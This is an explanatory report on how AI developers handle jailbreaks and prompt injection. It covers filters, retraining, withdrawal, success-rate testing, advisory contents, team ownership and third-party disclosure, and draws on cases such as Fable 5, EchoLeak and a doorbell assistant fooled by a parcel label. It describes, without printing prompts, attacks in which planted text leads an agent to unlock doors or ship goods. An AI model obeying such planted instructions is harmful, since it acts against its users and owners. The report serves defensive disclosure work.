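| A filter that blocks suspicious requests or answers | Days to weeks | Blocks some harmless requests | Good against attacks like those it learned from, uncertain against others |
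| New standing instructions for the model | Hours to days | Can change unrelated answers | Weak, because the model may not follow them every time |
| Retraining | Weeks or longer | Can change behaviour in unexpected places | Can reduce a whole type of flaw, without a guarantee |
| Withdrawal | Hours | Everyone loses the model | Complete on the developer's servers, none for downloaded copies |

Anthropic chose a filter for Fable 5. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and restored the model on 1 July. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. An older model answers the blocked requests.

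Even a small increase in false alarms can affect many people. If a developer gets a million harmless requests and 200 jailbreak attempts a day, a filter that stops 99% of the attempts lets two through. If the filter also blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it blocks 5,000 more of them a day. The developer may still be right to use it if the two successful jailbreaks could help someone attack a hospital, but not if they only produce rude poems.

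Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong way to handle jailbreaks because fixes need long-term work across several disciplines. They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Anthropic had a filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks, which supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on speed. But the 99% figure applies to only one technique, so the repair also supports Google on completeness.

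The developer can also return to an earlier version of the model, an option that the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, includes in its incident response framework for AI (CoSAI, 2025). This is quick, but the developer should first check whether the jailbreak also works on the older version.

The doorbell company can fix the parcel label problem better than any of these remedies would by requiring the owner's approval in the phone app before the assistant can unlock the door. The label may still fool the model, but that alone will no longer unlock the door. The jailbreak has no similar remedy, because the answer itself is harmful.

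Withdrawing a model disrupts customers who depend on it. After the Fable 5 suspension, the law firm Steptoe warned companies not to let anything critical depend on a single model. The doorbell company should make sure that its doorbells still ring, and that their owners can still get in, when the assistant is unavailable.

If the developer decides to leave the jailbreak in place, FIRST's process for accepting a risk still applies, but it protects fewer people. The owner of a faulty doorbell can read the advisory and switch the doorbell off, but someone harmed by another person's misuse of a model may never have heard of the model, so an advisory won't help them.

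### How much testing is enough?

The developer installs a filter and runs the student's prompts 300 more times. The jailbreak fails every time. If the tries are independent, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 1%. The calculation finds the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

Getting no successes in 300 tries doesn't prove that the jailbreak never works. Suppose it originally worked 30% of the time and the filter now misses one attempt in 100. If the filter's misses are independent of whether the jailbreak would have worked, the new success rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 300 tries would produce no successes about 41% of the time, but 10,000 attempts by attackers would produce about 30. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 tries with no successes.

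The limit also applies only to the inputs that the developer tested. Testing three hundred copies of the student's prompts gives the developer almost no information about a reworded version. The developer should therefore hold back some variants while building the filter and test them separately. It also needs a large set of ordinary requests to measure false alarms, and a set of old jailbreaks to check that they haven't started working again.

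Much larger tests have the same limit. CNAS reports that by January 2026 an Anthropic defence had withstood 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, this would suggest a success rate below about 0.002%, but attackers learn from their failures and invent new methods. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger attack in February, and in April it found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. This shows how quickly test results can become outdated, although it doesn't show that Anthropic's defence had failed, since GPT-5.5 is a different company's model.

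The student can try to get past the new filter, as finders do with ordinary patches. The vendor would learn much more if she succeeded than if she failed, since a failure would be only one more test.

### What should an advisory for a model contain?

A developer can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, and users may not notice. But companies that build on the model need to know about the change. For example, a new filter might make a doorbell assistant refuse to tell a delivery driver how to open the side gate, and the doorbell company could spend days looking for a mistake in its own code.

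EchoLeak shows that a vendor can publish a useful advisory even when customers have nothing to install. A company that used Copilot between January and May 2025 could at least learn that its data had been at risk. But GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives only a dash for the affected version and labels the product an exclusively hosted service. Customers had no version number to check, so the date of the fix was the most useful thing Microsoft could give them.

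*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues) recommends an exact identifier for every model and dataset that another company reuses. Ordinary users should also be able to see the identifier so they can include it in a report. A chatbot's identifier would have to cover its filters and standing instructions as well as the model. Otherwise, two people could see the same identifier but get different results because only one had the new filter.

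An advisory for the student's jailbreak might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Model 4, filter 11, on the website and the programming interface |
| Behaviour | Detailed answers on a subject the developer restricts |
| Success rate | 30 of 100 tries before the change, 0 of 300 after |
| Remedy | Filter 12, installed on 20 March; the model itself has not changed |
| Side effects | Blocks an extra 0.5% of harmless requests in testing |
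| Action for customers | Retest products that use the model, and report harmless requests that the filter blocks |
| Credit | The student, if she agrees |

The developer would leave out the prompts, because the flaw may still work at a low rate or on other companies' models.

This advisory probably wouldn't have a CVE identifier. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability requires harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. EchoLeak qualified because it exposed confidential data, but a jailbreak that only produces a forbidden answer is much harder to fit. Developers could number such flaws themselves, but two companies might then use different numbers for the same jailbreak, which is the confusion CVE exists to prevent. CERT/CC has published a vulnerability note on two jailbreaks that worked across several services, so a coordinator's note may be the best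 shared reference for now.

### Flaws that nobody can fix alone

*Policy Pulse* (2026), the newsletter of the campaign group disclose.io, argues that universal jailbreaks are coordination problems rather than one vendor's bugs. If the student's jailbreak works on five developers' models, one developer might install a filter in three days while another needs six weeks. Publishing after three days would expose the slower company's users, but waiting would leave other users without an explanation for the new refusals. FIRST's usual advice on embargoes applies, but no group of developers can know every affected model, because someone outside the group may have trained another.

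Confidentiality agreements make coordination harder. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some bounty programmes forbid finders to discuss even fixed jailbreaks, and don't make clear whether finders may tell another developer. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 lets finders tell other affected companies, and lets them publish once they have agreed a date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to exchange information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the arrangement.

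Bieringer and colleagues suggest another approach for flaws without a good fix, in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches for developers to use in the next round of training. Batches would reduce the paperwork, since teams would not have to negotiate an embargo for each flaw. There could be many to negotiate, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. But a batch is too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using, and a collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to steal. Developers should share the collection privately and handle urgent cases immediately.

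Released weights, the files that contain a trained model, are the hardest case. Once people download them, the developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. Users can also retrain their copies or run them without the original filters. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* noted that the US government had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a capable model with downloadable weights, and warned disclosure programmes to allow for modified copies that nobody controls.

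Old internet-connected doorbells also go unpatched, but their owners have a reason to install the update because the flaw exposes their homes. Someone who wants answers the model is supposed to refuse benefits from keeping the flawed version. An advisory can still help honest companies that run their own copies, because they can add a filter. Testing before release is the main protection against deliberate misuse.

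### Who owns the flaw?

In many AI companies, the student's jailbreak would belong to several teams. A security team protects the servers and accounts, a safety team trains the model to refuse, and a policy team writes the rules on what it may answer. The jailbreak could keep working because each team has a valid reason not to act. The security team could say that nobody has broken in, the policy team that its rule is already clear, and the safety team that it has no time to retrain the model before the next release.

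Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that people in organisations often assume security is another team's responsibility. AI makes that assumption easier, because companies haven't settled when to involve AI specialists and when to involve security staff. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report flaws from outside these companies, say they have had to use personal contacts to get findings to the right people. When Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to one developer's official address in October 2025, he received only an automated reply.

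Under FIRST's distributed model, a small core team would log the report and follow up with the three teams. This suits a company with many different AI products, but the core team needs an executive who can settle arguments about ownership. A centralised team would have its own testers and filter engineers and could block the jailbreak without asking anyone. It would still depend on the safety team for retraining, which uses the same researchers and computers as work on the next model.

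A hybrid structure seems best for a large developer. One response team would own each case from the first report to the advisory. It would also measure the success rate and adjust the filters. The policy team would decide within a fixed time whether the behaviour breaks a rule, and the safety team would retrain the model when filters aren't enough. A small company with one model could give all of this work to one central team.

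The companies also need to decide who can stop a product. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies on severe risks from their most advanced models. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), such policies address high-severity or extreme risks. Most jailbreaks are less serious, so a developer needs separate rules for them.

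Those rules could let the response team's on-call lead tighten a filter or disconnect a tool immediately. Withdrawing a model or delaying a release costs far more, so a named senior executive should decide, preferably one who isn't responsible for the launch date. The response team should be able to demand a decision within a set number of hours, and the executive needs a deputy for nights and holidays. If the chief executive overrules the executive, the company should record the reason.

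In the Fable 5 case, a government made the decision instead. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the settlement as a fragile truce. For future cases, CNAS recommends a range of responses, from a patch or broader changes to the safeguards to complete withdrawal, with access limited to people who prove their identity in between. A company can use the middle options only if it has built them beforehand. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so an order about foreign nationals led it to shut down access for everyone.

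FIRST's three levels need some changes for an AI developer. This version keeps the idea of basic, intermediate and advanced teams:

| | Basic | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A named owner for every report, and an executive who can withdraw a model | Deadlines for that decision, with cover at night | The response team can hold a release until the executive decides |
| Triage | Written rules for behaviour, and repeated tries | Severity levels, minimum success rates and a second reviewer | Appeals to outside experts |
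| Remedy | A filter, and a way to disconnect tools | Standard tests for false alarms and old jailbreaks | A search for related jailbreaks, with the results used in training |
| Disclosure | A reply to the finder and a notice to affected customers | Version numbers for models, filters and instructions | Agreed dates with other developers, and published success rates |

FIRST doesn't call for a bug bar, the written rules for what counts as a flaw, until the second (intermediate) maturity level. For flaws in AI models it belongs at the first level, because without it a team can't tell whether a report describes a flaw at all. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was creating a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. That would meet part of the intermediate level, but such a team is of limited use if it can't get anyone to decide what to do about the reports.

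### Adapt the process or replace it?

The leaders of Carnegie Mellon's AI security team, which works alongside CERT/CC, favour adaptation. They concluded that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that they also found that flaws occur throughout an AI system, not just in the model. They recommended attacking the system at every stage of development and training AI developers in security. Their team adds machine-learning specialists to the usual network engineers and administrators. EchoLeak fits this view well because the attack had to get past several separate safeguards around the model. The student's jailbreak fits it less well because the jailbreak can work without any failure outside the model.

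Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the British government's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute support bounties for people who get past a model's safeguards. According to Professional Security, their suggested principles also draw on existing practice, in this case the Centre's vulnerability disclosure toolkit. Their approach extends PSIRT practice to jailbreaks, which many security programmes exclude.

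The newer guidance on AI incidents is mostly for organisations that use AI, so it is closer to CSIRT work than PSIRT work. CoSAI keeps the incident response stages from NIST, the US standards institute, and adds records that ordinary systems don't produce, such as the prompts a model received, the tools it used and changes to its memory. Its playbooks cover attacks including prompt injection and corrupted training data. The doorbell company could use them after a burglary, but they would be less help in answering the student or writing an advisory.

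Japan AISI's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) also builds on the NIST stages. It adds two tests of an organisation's readiness, which are whether it can see what the AI is doing and whether it can control the part that has gone wrong. An organisation that can see the fault but not control it can only watch, while one that has control but can't see the cause may shut everything down to be safe. Japan AISI prefers to isolate only as much as is needed to solve the problem, such as the assistant's connection to the lock.

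One of Japan AISI's invented scenarios resembles the parcel label case. Hidden instructions in a report get an AI agent to ship goods without permission. The developer insists that the model is working normally, the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command, and the customer never learns the cause. With good records, the customer could trace the command and block it. The scenario illustrates the idea but isn't evidence that it works. Japan AISI also suggests that AI could eventually judge and contain incidents by itself, which would be risky if the attacker's text could influence that AI too.

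NIST is still deciding what to change. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two categories of incident. The first covers attacks on AI systems, for which NIST would update its cybersecurity guidance. The second covers harm caused by the misuse or malfunction of an AI system, for which NIST would write separate recommendations. The parcel label belongs in the first, and a shock to an owner who followed the wiring advice belongs in the second. A jailbreak could fall into both, because a person attacks the model's safeguards and then uses the answer to hurt someone else. If the categories have different response teams, NIST should say which team handles such a case.

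Bieringer and colleagues depart furthest from the PSIRT pattern. They argue that applying existing methods to AI security is "doomed to fail". Their main reasons are these:

- Similar attacks work on many models, so a list of weaknesses adds little. It would be more useful to record which ones attackers actually exploit.
- An attack can depend on a single input, and there may be far too many of those for a slow process designed for rare bugs.
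- Many attacks have no reliable fix, so an embargo may end with nothing to release.
- The cause may lie in data, weights or code from different companies, and proving which may be impossible.
- Companies often can't share a model or its data without giving away valuable secrets.

Microsoft received, fixed and published EchoLeak through the ordinary process, and a team can reduce the number of cases by opening one for each technique instead of each prompt. "Doomed" is therefore too strong for the vendor's part of the work. The argument is much stronger for jailbreaks that affect several companies, because one vendor's PSIRT can't see the others' models and the remedy may never be complete.

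For these cases, Bieringer and colleagues want an independent third party to receive and check reports. If a developer couldn't reveal its model, the third party could confirm that the same flaw appears in a substitute. It would control access to sensitive details, publish totals and submit to regular audits. They doubt that a national government body would suit the role, pointing to the 2025 scare over US funding for MITRE, which runs the CVE programme. They also reject insurance companies as not independent enough.

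CNAS would give much of this work to CAISI and the US National Security Agency, which have the expertise to test dangerous jailbreaks and can alert other parts of the government. But foreign developers may be reluctant to send an American intelligence agency their unfixed flaws, and even American ones may hesitate after the Fable 5 order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC, with developer-funded bounties. The bounties would attract finders, but the organisation would need protection from developers that threatened to stop paying after a harsh rating. Under either proposal, a third party can confirm a jailbreak and tell every affected company, but it can't retrain their models, so each developer still needs its own team.
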